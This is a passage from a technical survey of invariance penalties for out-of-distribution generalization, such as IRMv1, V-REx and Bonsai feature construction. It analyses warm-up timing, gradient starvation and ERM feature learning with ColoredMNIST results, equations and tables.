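Even a small weight can have a large effect. Karlekar and colleagues also added the penalties to their own method, which learns one direction shared by all environments and a correction for each, at fixed weights of 0.3, 0.8 and 1. The V-REx penalty raised the shared direction's accuracy on validation data from 84.5% to about 88%, and the IRM penalty lowered it to about 71%. Both results were almost the same at all three weights. The IRM result may come from the design of the model, which fixes the length of the shared direction. The IRM term penalizes outputs of the wrong size, and a direction of fixed length can change the size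 of its outputs only by turning.

### When to raise it

Krueger and colleagues call the timing of the increase in penalty weight critical, and discuss it in an appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. They got their best results on ColoredMNIST by raising the weight abruptly after about 100 epochs. An exponential schedule did significantly worse, although test accuracy stayed above 50%. They did not publish the figures or explain the difference.

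In their account of the timing, the network first learns predictive features, and the penalty then selects the stable ones. If the penalty comes too early, it has no features to select from and pushes the model to predict a constant. The curves for ordinary training fit this account. Within a few epochs, accuracy reached about 85% on the training data and 15% on the test data, as expected of a model that follows colour. Accuracy on grey digits kept improving over the following epochs, so the network was still learning shape, although this did not show in its accuracy on coloured digits.

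Waiting too long to raise the penalty weight also fails. A network that has memorized its training examples has a loss near zero in every environment, so the risks hardly differ, the gradients are tiny, and a penalty introduced at that stage has almost no effect. In a long ERM run, both penalties fell towards zero for this reason, even though neither was in the loss.

Krueger and colleagues therefore proposed holding out some data from the training environments and raising the weight when the gap between training and validation accuracy starts to widen. This rule needs no test data. The signal is easy to read on ColoredMNIST, because any training accuracy above 85% is memorization. Raising the weight at about this point gave the best test accuracy.

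The evidence for this rule is limited. Krueger and colleagues found the rule by looking at ColoredMNIST runs. They described their evidence as observational and said it needed testing on a different task. The rule also works only if overfitting begins after the useful features have formed. This is true of a small network on ColoredMNIST, but with a large network or a small dataset, overfitting could begin first.

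### How much depends on the warm-up

Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, tested the timing more widely. They ran nine out-of-distribution training methods, including IRMv1 and V-REx, on ColoredMNIST after 0, 50, 100, 150, 200 or 250 epochs of ERM. For every combination they tried five penalty weights, from 1,000 to 100,000 for most methods, and kept the weight and stopping point with the best test accuracy. Nobody could select by test accuracy in practice, so the results show roughly the best that each method can do.

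Without a warm-up, all nine methods failed at all five weights. With one, the final accuracy depended on its length in no consistent way, and too long a warm-up could cost more than 20 points. Even with the best length, no method matched the oracle. Zhang and colleagues give exact figures for six of the methods:

| Method | Test accuracy without warm-up (%) | Test accuracy with the best warm-up (%) |
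|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 54.0 | 68.9 |
| V-REx | 53.1 | 69.3 |
| Fishr | 53.9 | 69.2 |
| Spectral decoupling | 49.8 | 65.5 |
| CLOvE | 43.9 | 63.7 |
| IGA | 51.8 | 50.7 |
| ERM | 27.3 | 27.3 |
| Oracle | 72.1 | |

Fishr and IGA penalize differences between the gradients of the environments, spectral decoupling penalizes large outputs, and CLOvE penalizes badly calibrated confidence. Most of these methods gained 15 points or more from the warm-up, but IGA gained nothing. The comparison somewhat favours the warm-up results in the right-hand column, because for most methods each result there is the best of 625 candidates (five warm-up lengths, five weights and 25 stopping points), against 125 in the other column. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing by test accuracy favours the models with a warm-up, because the length of the warm-up matters so much.

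The effect of a longer warm-up can be similarly unpredictable in the two-bit version of ColoredMNIST. Zhang and colleagues plotted the penalties for a case in which shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time, and colour disagrees 10% of the time in one environment and 30% in the other. The penalties were low near zero, where a random network starts, and along a long, narrow ravine elsewhere. They often rose along the path from the ERM solution to the invariant one.

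For IRMv1 with half the squared error as the loss, the ERM solution is $0.665x_1+0.281x_2$, where $x_1$ is shape and $x_2$ is colour. Its penalty is only 0.000013. The invariant solution $0.8x_1$ has a penalty of zero, but every route to it passes through a penalty of at least 0.000037. At $\lambda=10{,}000$, the total loss therefore has to rise by about 0.24 before it can fall towards the invariant solution. The penalty falls all the way from the ERM solution to the shortcut solution $0.625x_1+0.331x_2$, which uses more colour. A full warm-up thus takes the model past the barrier near zero but leaves another barrier between it and the invariant solution.

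A network trained on the real ColoredMNIST images can change in many more ways than this example allows, and with 25% label noise this shortcut does not exist. The example still shows why a converged warm-up may not be a good starting point for the penalty. The length of the warm-up also determines which features the network can use when the penalty weight increases.

### Starting from the correct solution

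If poor optimization were the only problem, a model that started at the right solution would stay there. Zhang and colleagues tested this by first training a network on digits without the colour cue, so it relied on shape alone. They then trained it further on the coloured digits with the penalty switched on, using the largest weight in each method's search range (100,000 for IRMv1 and V-REx).

Zhang and colleagues plotted six of the original nine methods. All six drifted away from the correct solution, and their test accuracy fell as they went back to relying on colour. The paper left out Fish, which had failed to learn the task, and two other methods whose accuracy dropped too fast to be worth plotting.

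They concluded that these penalties are both too strong to optimize and too weak to enforce their constraints. Both can be true because they apply at different distances from the solution. Far from it, a large penalty's gradient overwhelms the risk's and drives the model towards the nearest point where the penalty is zero. At an exact solution, the penalty is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero. The risk's gradient still pushes the model towards using colour there, and at first the penalty does not counteract it.

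A linear model with the correlations of ColoredMNIST gives an idea of the sizes. Shape has a correlation of 0.5 with the label, and colour has 0.6 in one environment and 0.8 in the other. The loss is half the squared error, and the correct solution is $0.5x_1$. From there, adding a small amount $\beta_2$ of colour lowers the average risk at a rate of 0.525 per unit. If the model adjusts its use of shape at the same time, the IRMv1 penalty grows by only $0.0025\,\beta_2^2$. For large weights, the balance between the two is close to

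$$\beta_2\approx\frac{0.525}{1.98+0.005\lambda}.$$

The model would settle at a colour coefficient of 0.075 for a penalty weight of $\lambda=1{,}000$, 0.010 for 10,000 and 0.001 for 100,000. The coefficient is very close to zero at the largest weight, but no finite weight removes colour completely.

The same model shows why an objective with a large penalty weight is hard to optimize. Around the correct solution, the penalty curves more than 200 times as sharply in its steepest direction as in its flattest. Steps short enough to be stable in the steepest direction make very slow progress in the flattest.

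Zhang and colleagues offer two possible causes for the drift: the penalty may be too weak, or the constraint may have unwanted solutions of the kind Kamath and colleagues described. The linear estimate is evidence against a weak penalty, at least for IRMv1, and against the two-bit shortcut, which does not exist when 25% of the labels are flipped. The remaining explanation is the network's flexibility. With two hidden layers of 390 units, it can use colour in ways that keep the measured penalty small on its 50,000 training images, for example by memorizing some of the exceptions. The experiment does not settle the matter, but if this explanation is correct, raising the weight further would not have stopped the drift.

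### Penalties that remove a shortcut and penalties that shrink it

*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Pinli Wang, Yue He and Peng Cui, August 2026) analyzes what happens to a shortcut as the penalty weight rises, leaving aside how training gets there. It borrows its method from Lev Landau's theory of phase transitions in physics, which describes, for example, how a magnet loses its magnetism at a certain temperature. For a magnet, the theory expands the energy in powers of the magnetization near zero. In the paper, the training loss replaces the energy, the model's use of a feature replaces the magnetization, and the penalty weight replaces the temperature.

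Their basic model has one feature $x$ and predicts $w\theta x$, the product of two trainable weights and the input. This "bilinear" model is the smallest possible two-layer network. Apart from a constant, its loss is

$$-a\,w\theta+\tfrac12 m\,(w\theta)^2+\tfrac12\mu\,(w^2+\theta^2)+\tfrac12\gamma\,\big(\lambda_2w^2+\lambda_4(w\theta)^2\big).$$

The signal $a$ measures how well the feature predicts the label, and the sensitivity $\gamma$ measures how much the feature changes between environments. The curvature of the ordinary loss is $m$, and $\mu$ is the strength of weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small. The penalty weight is $\lambda_2$ for a *quadratic* penalty and $\lambda_4$ for a *quartic* one. When the network's weights are near zero, the quadratic penalty grows with their square and the quartic penalty with their fourth power.

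When $w$ and $\theta$ are tiny, the terms in $(w\theta)^2$ are negligible. Using the feature then pays only if the gain $a\,w\theta$ can exceed the terms in $w^2$ and $\theta^2$, which requires $a^2>\mu(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma)$. Solving for $\lambda_2$ gives the threshold above which the model drops the feature entirely:

$$\lambda_{2,c}=\frac{a^2/\mu-\mu}{\gamma}.$$

Below the threshold, the coefficient that the model ends up with is

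$$|w\theta|=\frac{|a|-\sqrt{\mu(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma)}}{m+\lambda_4\gamma}.$$

The quadratic weight reduces the numerator, which reaches zero at the threshold. The quartic weight only increases the denominator, so the coefficient shrinks without ever vanishing. For $a=0.5$, $\mu=0.2$, $\gamma=1$ and $m=2.25$, a case that Wang and colleagues use in their own tests, the threshold is $0.25/0.2-0.2=1.05$:

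| Penalty weight | Coefficient with a quadratic penalty | Coefficient with a quartic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.092 |
| 1.05 | 0 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.003 |

Each feature has its own threshold, so a quadratic penalty can remove a shortcut and keep a stable feature when the shortcut's threshold is lower. For example, at the same weight decay, a stable feature with $a=0.5$ and a sensitivity of 0.1 has a threshold of 10.5, while a more predictive shortcut with $a=0.8$ and a sensitivity of 1 has a threshold of 3.0. Any penalty weight between these values removes the shortcut and keeps the stable feature, although it shrinks that feature too. The order of removal depends on each feature's signal relative to its sensitivity, so a strong shortcut can be removed first if it varies enough between environments.

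These numbers depend strongly on weight decay. Reducing $\mu$ from 0.2 to 0.01 in the tabulated case raises the threshold from 1.05 to about 25. Two people who use the same penalty on the same data can therefore need quite different penalty weights if their weight decay differs.

Training also slows down near the threshold. At the learning rate of 0.03 that Wang and colleagues used, their formula implies that a small remainder of the shortcut takes about 900 steps to shrink to a tenth of its size when $\lambda_2=2.05$, and about 11,500 steps when $\lambda_2=1.1$, just above the threshold. If a run stops too early, a weight that is large enough can therefore appear too small.

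Neither IRMv1 nor V-REx is a quadratic penalty in the usual case. For a squared error, the IRMv1 penalty on this model is the average over environments of $(-c_e\beta+q_e\beta^2)^2$, where $\beta=w\theta$, $c_e$ is the average of $xy$ in environment $e$ and $q_e$ is the average of $x^2$. Since $\beta$ is a product of two weights, the expansion has a quartic term, a sixth-order term that is negative for a useful feature, and a positive eighth-order term. Because of the negative term, a feature can respond irregularly as the penalty weight rises. Wang and colleagues predict non-monotonic paths with sharp drops at large penalty weights, and their experiments with IRMv1 showed non-monotonic paths.

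A sharp drop can arise with a single shortcut. If the shortcut's correlation with the label is 0.6 in one environment and 0.8 in the other, and there is no weight decay, its best coefficient is 0.70 at $\lambda=0$ and still about 0.69 at $\lambda=49$. Near $\lambda=50$, the best coefficient drops to nearly zero. Someone who tried penalty weights of 1, 10 and 40 would see almost no effect and might conclude that the penalty does not work. Even at a larger weight, gradient descent may not reach the near-zero coefficient, because it would have to cross the barrier between the two solutions.

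The V-REx penalty's expansion around zero starts with a quartic term if a model that outputs zero has the same risk in every environment, as it does in classification with balanced classes. The shortcut then fades gradually. If those risks differ, the penalty also has a quadratic term, which can have the wrong sign. In the report's first example, a two-input regression, the environment with the larger variance has the higher risk at zero and the stronger link between $X_2$ and the target. Near zero, the penalty therefore falls as the model relies more on $X_2$.

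Penalties with a proper quadratic term, such as IGA and those that match the environments' average features, can eliminate a feature at a finite weight. Wang and colleagues stress that these penalties may also eliminate stable features if they measure sensitivity badly. In their tests, the penalties harmed stable features at lower weights with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192, because random differences between the samples looked like real differences between the environments.

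The threshold and the coefficient formula are exact only for the bilinear model with a squared error and explicit quadratic and quartic penalties. For other smooth losses and networks, the expansion describes behavior near the point where a feature disappears. The same types of path appeared in ReLU networks and in a test with MNIST digits, but the changes occurred at different weights in different networks. The theory can therefore help in choosing a penalty and interpreting a sweep over weights. It cannot yet be used to calculate the weight for a new dataset, and Wang and colleagues list predicting useful ranges as future work.

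### Setting a tolerance instead of a weight

Constrained optimization offers a way to avoid choosing $\lambda$ directly. The user sets a tolerance $\varepsilon$ for the penalty $P$ and minimizes the risk subject to $P\le\varepsilon$. A *primal-dual* method does this by updating the weight along with the model:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(P-\varepsilon)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The weight rises while the penalty is above the tolerance and falls when it is below. Pareto invariant risk minimization also adapts the balance at every step, but with a multi-objective solver.

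A new network has outputs near zero and hardly any penalty, so $\lambda$ stays at zero and the warm-up starts by itself. The end of the warm-up is harder to control, because the IRMv1 penalty rises while the model is learning any useful feature, including an invariant one. In the one-feature example with a correlation of 0.8, the penalty peaks at 0.026 when the coefficient reaches half its final value. With a large $\eta$, $\lambda$ could rise sharply at that point and push the model's outputs back to zero.

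The tolerance is also hard to choose. On ColoredMNIST it has to be above the penalty of about 0.000005 that sampling noise produces, and far below the 0.0075 of a colour-only model. Even a tolerance of 0.00002 would allow a colour coefficient of about 0.09, according to the linear estimate above. The constraint also admits every model that the penalty fails to detect, such as the relative-clause classifier, whose penalty is zero.

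## Why the result depends on the features learned first

The warm-up matters because during it the network learns the features that training with the penalty later selects from. Gradient descent learns some features faster than others, and on ColoredMNIST it learns colour well before shape.

### How an easy feature starves a harder one

For two classes labelled $-1$ and $+1$, the cross-entropy of one example is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is the label times the model's output. The margin is positive when the model is right. The slope of the loss with respect to $m$ has size $1/(1+e^m)$, which is 0.5 at $m=0$, 0.05 at $m=3$ and 0.007 at $m=5$. This slope multiplies the example's contribution to the gradient, so once the model classifies a digit correctly and confidently by its colour, that digit contributes almost nothing to learning shape.

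Suppose that two features always match the label, but the first has three times the amplitude of the second. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are their contributions to the margin, gradient descent with small steps gives

$$\frac{du_1}{dt}=\frac{9}{1+e^{u_1+u_2}},\qquad \frac{du_2}{dt}=\frac{1}{1+e^{u_1+u_2}}.$$

The weaker feature then supplies a tenth of the margin throughout training, although it is just as reliable as the stronger one. If it were the only feature, it would get much further in the same time:

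| Margin reached | Gradient factor | Weak feature's contribution | Its contribution if trained alone for the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 4.7 |

This effect is called *gradient starvation*, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). In that paper, the stronger feature is the one that occurs in more of the examples of a class. A feature can also be easy to learn because it is simple. Gradient descent tends to fit simple functions before complicated ones, which is known as *simplicity bias*. For example, a network can detect colour by comparing two colour channels, but it has to combine many pixels to recognize a digit.

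*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) defines the effect formally. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if making $i$ stronger lowers the trained model's response to $j$. The paper proves that this happens for two features of unequal strength that occur in the same examples. The proof assumes two classes, weak coupling between the features, and a network so wide that training barely changes its internal features, so it covers how a network divides its response among fixed features but not how it forms new ones.

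In another experiment, a small network was trained on two crescent-shaped classes in the plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the crescents were shifted slightly so that a straight line was enough, it used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimizer did not restore the curved boundary.

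Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalizes large outputs, so the margins stay small and the examples keep contributing to the gradient. On ColoredMNIST it reached 68.4% test accuracy without using the environment labels, against 23.7% for ERM. The model had still learned colour, but spectral decoupling had made shape strong enough to outweigh it. On blank images that kept only the reversed colour, it scored 9.4%, the same as ERM, while IRM scored 49.6%. Pezeshki and colleagues tuned every method in this comparison on the test environment.

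Starvation is weaker when the easy feature sometimes predicts the wrong label. Colour does so for 15% of the ColoredMNIST training images, and on those images a colour-based model has a negative margin and a large gradient factor. If the model has fitted colour perfectly and learned nothing about shape, the average factor is 0.255, compared with 0.5 at the start, so the gradient for learning shape has fallen only by about half.

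### What ERM learns and what the penalty can change

*Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) analyzes how ordinary training and IRMv1 act on the same features. In its data model, each input has two patches. The first contains an invariant and a spurious feature, each with a positive or negative sign, and the second contains only random noise. The sign of the invariant feature disagrees with the label with probability $\alpha$ in every environment, while the sign of the spurious feature disagrees with probability $\beta_e$, which depends on the environment. Setting $\alpha=0.25$, with $\beta_e=0.1$ in one environment and $0.2$ in another, reproduces the error rates of ColoredMNIST.

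The network has one layer of trainable filters and a fixed output layer. For the main result the filters are linear, so the whole network is a linear function of its input. At each step of ERM, every filter's alignment with the invariant feature changes by an amount proportional to

$$\sum_e\frac{1}{n_e}\sum_{i}\frac{a_i}{1+e^{m_i}},$$

where $n_e$ is the number of examples in environment $e$, and $a_i$ is $+1$ if the feature agrees with the label of example $i$ and $-1$ if it does not. The same formula holds for the spurious feature. It contains the gradient factor from the logistic loss, so each example counts for less as its margin grows.

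Chen and colleagues proved that ERM learns both the invariant and the spurious feature if each predicts the label better than chance. If the spurious feature is more reliable on average, ERM also learns it faster at every step. The proof requires enough data, small initial weights, little noise and a suitable learning rate.

With the ColoredMNIST error rates, the initial growth rates of shape and colour are in the ratio 0.25 to 0.35. With unlimited data, their coefficients in the output converge to $\ln(0.75/0.25)=1.10$ and $\ln(0.85/0.15)=1.73$, the log-odds that each feature is right. These coefficients are optimal for the training data, so ERM has learned shape as well as it could. It still follows colour whenever the two disagree, because colour has the larger coefficient.

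The IRMv1 penalty changes this balance mainly by reweighting environments. It multiplies the ERM gradient of environment $e$ by $1+2\lambda C_e$, where $C_e$ is the gradient with respect to the dummy scale, and adds a term that depends on the curvature of the loss. Chen and colleagues proved that neither feature grows much in a network trained from scratch with a large penalty weight, however many environments there are. If ERM has converged first, the next step with the penalty strengthens the invariant feature, shape, and weakens the spurious one, colour. With unlimited data, the penalty lowers colour's coefficient about 1.9 times as fast as it raises shape's.

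Chen and colleagues also show that if the warm-up leaves the invariant feature near zero while the spurious one grows, the next training step weakens the invariant feature even more. They conclude that IRMv1 needs well-learned features to start from and rarely learns new ones.

The proofs of the two warm-up results cover a single step, linear filters and the ColoredMNIST error rates. The second result also depends on how much the model has learned to use colour. With unlimited data and shape's coefficient at zero, the penalty lowers that coefficient only while colour's coefficient is below about 1.56, where the model is still underconfident overall. At 1.73, the value that ERM would reach, the penalty raises shape's coefficient. The result therefore applies to a warm-up that stopped too early, not to every network with a weak invariant feature.

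A weak feature is also slow to change when all layers are trainable. In the bilinear model $w\theta x$ of the previous section, the gradient for $\theta$ is proportional to $w$, and the gradient for $w$ is proportional to $\theta$. While both are near zero, neither the risk nor the penalty changes them quickly. This effect does not occur in Chen and colleagues' network because its output layer is fixed.

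### How well experiments support the theory

Chen and colleagues first simulated their model with 2,500 examples per environment and a penalty weight of 100 million. Neither the invariant nor the spurious coefficient grew without a warm-up, but after one, the penalty raised the invariant coefficient and lowered the spurious one.

They then trained networks on ColoredMNIST, froze the features and applied several penalties to the final classifier alone. With ERM features, IRMv1 reached 59.8% test accuracy. The next section describes a procedure designed to learn a wider range of features, and with those features IRMv1 reached 70.6%, close to the oracle's 72.0%. Since the penalty was the same, the features account for the difference.

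Chen and colleagues repeated this experiment on a version of ColoredMNIST in which shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time and colour 20% or 25%. Shape is now the more reliable feature, so according to the theory ERM should learn it faster. Yet IRMv1 reached only 73.8% accuracy on frozen ERM features, against 82.3% on the richer features and 86.6% for the oracle. This is probably because shape is harder to extract from an image than colour. Both are equally easy to extract in the theory's data model, and Chen and colleagues list feature difficulty among the factors their theory omits.

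The evidence that training with a penalty rarely adds new features is less clear. If the penalty could only reweight existing features, letting it change them should help little. On standard ColoredMNIST, IRMv1 scored 67.3% with trainable features and 59.8% with frozen ones. Of the seven penalties tested, four did better with trainable features and three with frozen ones. The comparison is imperfect because the trainable runs used several warm-up lengths, while the frozen features came from a fixed 150 epochs.

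### The case that ERM features are already sufficient

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, argued that the main problem is in the last layer. They fine-tuned a pretrained image network, ResNet-50, with ERM on the training environments of several DomainBed datasets and froze its features. They then trained a new linear classifier on labelled data from all environments, including the test environment, and evaluated it on separate examples. They call using the test environment's labels "cheating", since nobody would have them in practice, but the result gives a lower bound on how well a linear classifier can do with these features.

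The new classifier beat the best existing methods by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. It usually came close to a network trained end to end with the same access to the test environment, but was about five points behind on a few environments. The same procedure did not work well on the pretrained features before fine-tuning, so ERM on the training environments had made the features useful. This control matters because a linear classifier can fit almost anything if it has enough features, even arbitrary ones.

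Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found similar results when the spurious feature was known. On synthetic images that combined a core feature with a spurious one, some models were wrong on every example in their worst group, yet a linear classifier could recover the core feature from their representations. On photographs of birds, models that relied on the background had learned the birds' features almost as well as models trained without that shortcut. Retraining the last layer on a small dataset without the spurious correlation corrected much of the error.

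*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) examined group DRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst-performing group. Most of its advantage over ERM came from better weights in the last layer. After the same last-layer retraining, ERM and group DRO performed about equally well.

If the features are good enough, an invariance penalty should work better on a frozen representation than in a network trained end to end. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested this using only the training environments. IRM had higher average accuracy than ERM in 13 of 18 test environments, by up to 3.3 points. Earlier end-to-end comparisons had found IRM well behind ERM in some of these environments. But ERM did about as well as IRM when each environment was weighted to offset its size, so much of the gain probably came from balancing the environments rather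 than from invariance.

### Where sufficiency fails

In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022) proved that ERM learns the core features when they leave much less label noise unexplained than the spurious features do. Otherwise, ERM can leave the features worse than they were after pretraining.

Differences in label noise help to reconcile the results. In the bird photographs, the bird's appearance almost always determines the label, so a model has to learn features of the bird to classify images where the background is misleading. In ColoredMNIST, a quarter of the labels contradict the digit's shape, and colour predicts the label more accurately. The view that ERM features suffice is therefore easier to support with bird photographs than with ColoredMNIST.

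Even where the condition holds, retraining the last layer does not fully solve the problem. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that on medical data it could raise the accuracy of the worst group, but the models remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

Results from Chen and colleagues on WILDS also give the last layer a large role. In the table, "retrained" means that they refitted the last layer on extra data in which the spurious correlation did not hold:

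| Dataset and measure | ERM | ERM features, last layer retrained | Richer features, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, worst-group accuracy (%) | 55.5 | 77.3 | 77.3 |
| Satellite images, worst-region accuracy (%) | 33.6 | 42.0 | 43.5 |
| Product reviews, accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers (%) | 51.1 | 48.0 | 49.3 |
| Wildlife photographs, macro F1 | 28.2 | 23.2 | 23.5 |

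Retraining helped far more than richer features did on the first two datasets, but it reduced performance on the other two. The retrained models had additional data, so the gains do not fairly measure what a penalty could achieve with the training environments alone.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "sufficient". Rosenfeld and colleagues asked whether a classifier trained with labels from the test environment could use the features, while Chen and colleagues asked whether IRMv1 could use them without those labels. A low-amplitude feature can be sufficient in the first sense but not the second. With enough labelled data, a linear classifier can give it a very large weight. But gradient descent increases a feature's contribution in proportion to the square of its amplitude, so a feature with a tenth of the amplitude takes about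 100 times as long to learn.

An experiment could measure how well a linear classifier recovers shape from the network's features on randomly coloured images, both just before the penalty starts and at the end of training. If recovery improved more than in a network that continued with ERM for the same time, the penalty would have helped the network learn shape. If recovery stayed the same while test accuracy rose, the penalty would only have changed how the network weights its existing features.

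Rescaling the ERM features would show whether a useful feature is missing or only weak. The test would be to freeze those features, give every direction the same variance and apply the penalty again. If IRMv1 then did as well as it does on richer features, the useful information would have been present but too weak to use.

Rosenfeld and colleagues propose domain-adjusted regression, which rescales the features separately in each environment to mean zero and equal variance in every direction, then fits one linear classifier to the rescaled features from all environments. On the four environments of Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects in different visual styles, it beat IRM on the same frozen features by 1.9 to 2.6 points. This suggests that some useful information was poorly scaled, but the method also aligns the environments, so the gain may not be due to scale alone.

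### Pretrained models and measuring features during training

A large pretrained model already has many features before the penalty is applied or any of the task's data is used. In the 2026 text experiments by Grunenwald and colleagues, IRMv1 succeeded even though the language model stayed fixed, so the useful features must already have been present and the penalty only had to change their weights. The shortcuts in those experiments were planted, so the result may not hold for natural ones.

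Frozen features do not help if the penalty cannot detect the shortcut. In Karlekar and colleagues' 2026 test with singular and plural subjects, the penalty could not detect it, so the low accuracy is not evidence that the language model lacked the right features.

Fine-tuning the whole pretrained model makes the result depend once more on the order in which features are learned. Chen and colleagues point out that ERM can distort useful pretrained features when the new data contains an easy shortcut. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, fine-tuning made the features good enough. Which effect is larger probably depends on how good the pretrained features are and how strong the shortcut is.

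Accuracy alone does not show how much a network's features have changed. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) found that test accuracy rose both in networks whose internal features barely changed during training and in networks that learned new ones. They propose measuring *manifold capacity* instead. The network's activations for each class form a cloud of points, and the capacity is high if a linear classifier can still separate the clouds after a random projection to few dimensions. In their experiments, this measure tracked the amount of feature learning better than conventional measures did, and it showed distinct stages within a single training run.

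Such a measure could help decide when the network has learned enough during warm-up, but the result would depend on how the activations are grouped into clouds. On ColoredMNIST, colour alone separates most examples of the two classes, so a high capacity for the class labels could just mean that the network had learned the colour shortcut. Grouping the activations by digit, on images with random colours, would measure how well the network separates the digits by shape.

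## Building a rich representation before applying the penalty

If a penalty mostly selects among features that the network already has, the network should learn as many useful features as possible before the penalty starts. Zhang and colleagues proposed an algorithm for this in the same 2022 paper as their warm-up experiments, which showed how much the starting point matters. Its formal name is Rich Feature Construction, but they call it Bonsai because it holds back the features that a network learns most easily, as constant trimming keeps a bonsai tree small.

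### How Bonsai finds and combines features

The algorithm runs in two stages, discovery and synthesis:

1. Train a model with ERM on the pooled data, and stop when validation data shows overfitting.
2. Split the training examples into those the model classifies correctly and those it gets wrong.
3. Train a new network from scratch. At each step, reduce the average loss of whichever group currently has the higher one.
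4. Split the examples again by the new model's mistakes, add the two new groups to the list and repeat for a preset number of rounds.
5. For the synthesis, train one network to reproduce the predictions of all these models.

None of these steps uses the environment labels. The user needs them only afterwards, to train with an invariance penalty on the finished features.

The test for new features compares two losses. Let $\Phi_k$ be the features found so far, $w$ a linear classifier on top of them, and $C_i$ the average loss on group $i$. The lowest worst-group loss that the old features allow is

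$$R_{\text{old}}=\min_{w}\max_i C_i(\Phi_k,w).$$

Now let the features change as well:

$$R_{\text{new}}=\min_{\Phi,\,w}\max_i C_i(\Phi,w).$$

If $R_{\text{new}}$ is lower than $R_{\text{old}}$, the new model does something no linear classifier on the old features can do, so its last layer must contain at least one feature that is not a linear combination of the old ones. Average loss would be a poor test of this, because a network can lower it by getting better at examples it already classifies correctly.

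The argument shows that a feature is new, but not that it is invariant. A network can also lower its worst-group loss by memorizing the difficult examples, which is why every round stops when validation performance gets worse. The practical algorithm never computes $R_{\text{old}}$, so the user has to decide how many rounds to run.

### Two rounds on ColoredMNIST

In the first round, ERM learns to follow colour. Colour matches the label for 85% of the training images, so the split produces a large group in which colour is always right and a small group in which it is always wrong. The table gives the average cross-entropy of three simple predictors in each group:

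| Predictor | Colour right (85% of images) | Colour wrong (15% of images) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, 85% confident | 0.16 | 1.90 |
| Constant | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Shape, 75% confident | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Using colour in either direction raises one group's loss above 0.69, so a model whose only feature is colour can't achieve a lower worst-group loss than a constant prediction. Shape matches the label 75% of the time in both groups, and using it lowers the worst-group loss to 0.56, so the second round favours shape. In effect, the second round gives the two groups equal weight, so an image with a misleading colour counts 5.7 times as much as one with a helpful colour.

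A real network has usually learned something about shape by the end of the first round, so the second round strengthens that feature rather than learning it from scratch. Zhang and colleagues trained the rounds for 50 and 500 epochs, the lengths that gave the best validation accuracy on data like the training set.

A third round would have four groups, because the shape model's mistakes split the images again. No classifier based on shape and colour can get the worst of the four losses below 0.69, so a model could learn nothing more except by memorizing.

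The synthesis has to keep both colour and shape. The colour model and the shape model give the same answer for about two-thirds of the training images, and on those a single feature could reproduce both models' answers. The synthesis loss therefore gives half its weight to the images that at least one model got wrong, which raises the share of images where the two disagree from 33% to 45%. A separate linear output layer predicts each model's answers from the shared features. If these layers were more powerful, the shared part could simply copy the image and leave them to extract the colour and shape.

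Bonsai works only if the easy feature sometimes predicts the wrong label. If colour matched every label, the first model would make no mistakes, so there would be no second group. Zhang and colleagues argue that no further round is needed then, because the features already predict perfectly in every training environment. But those features could still be a shortcut that fails in other environments.

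### What the features add on ColoredMNIST

Zhang and colleagues trained six methods from four starting points. In the last column they froze the Bonsai features and trained only a linear classifier on top:

| Method | Random start | Best ERM warm-up | Bonsai, trainable | Bonsai, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 54.0 | 68.9 | 66.5 | 69.9 |
| V-REx | 53.1 | 69.3 | 70.3 | 69.9 |
| Fishr | 53.9 | 69.2 | 70.2 | 69.4 |
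| Spectral decoupling | 49.8 | 65.5 | 69.8 | 70.4 |
| CLOvE | 43.9 | 63.7 | 67.1 | 68.4 |
| IGA | 51.8 | 50.7 | 69.4 | 70.0 |
| ERM | 27.3 | 27.3 | 43.4 | 35.6 |

The figures are test accuracies in percent, and the oracle reached 72.1%. As in the warm-up experiments, Zhang and colleagues chose all settings using test accuracy, including the warm-up length in the second column. Frozen Bonsai features improve IRMv1 by only one point over that generous baseline. The larger benefits are that the user no longer has to guess the warm-up length and that all six methods, including IGA, which no warm-up had helped, end up within two points of each other.

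Freezing the features helped four of the six methods, IRMv1 most of all. A trainable network can go back to relying on colour even if it starts out correct. With frozen features, training can change only about 390 weights, too few to memorize many of the 50,000 training images. The classifier could still come to rely on colour, but the penalty would then increase. Training with frozen features is slow. For IRMv1, the candidate stopping points ran up to 3,000 epochs, compared with 48 when the features were trainable.

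The ERM row shows that the penalty is necessary on this task, since ERM still relies on colour when both features are available. Its score of 35.6% probably overstates how well it does, because the best stopping point may come before the classifier relies fully on colour. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test in their 2023 study of feature learning, ERM on frozen Bonsai features scored 11.2%.

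### Methods that look for the second-easiest feature

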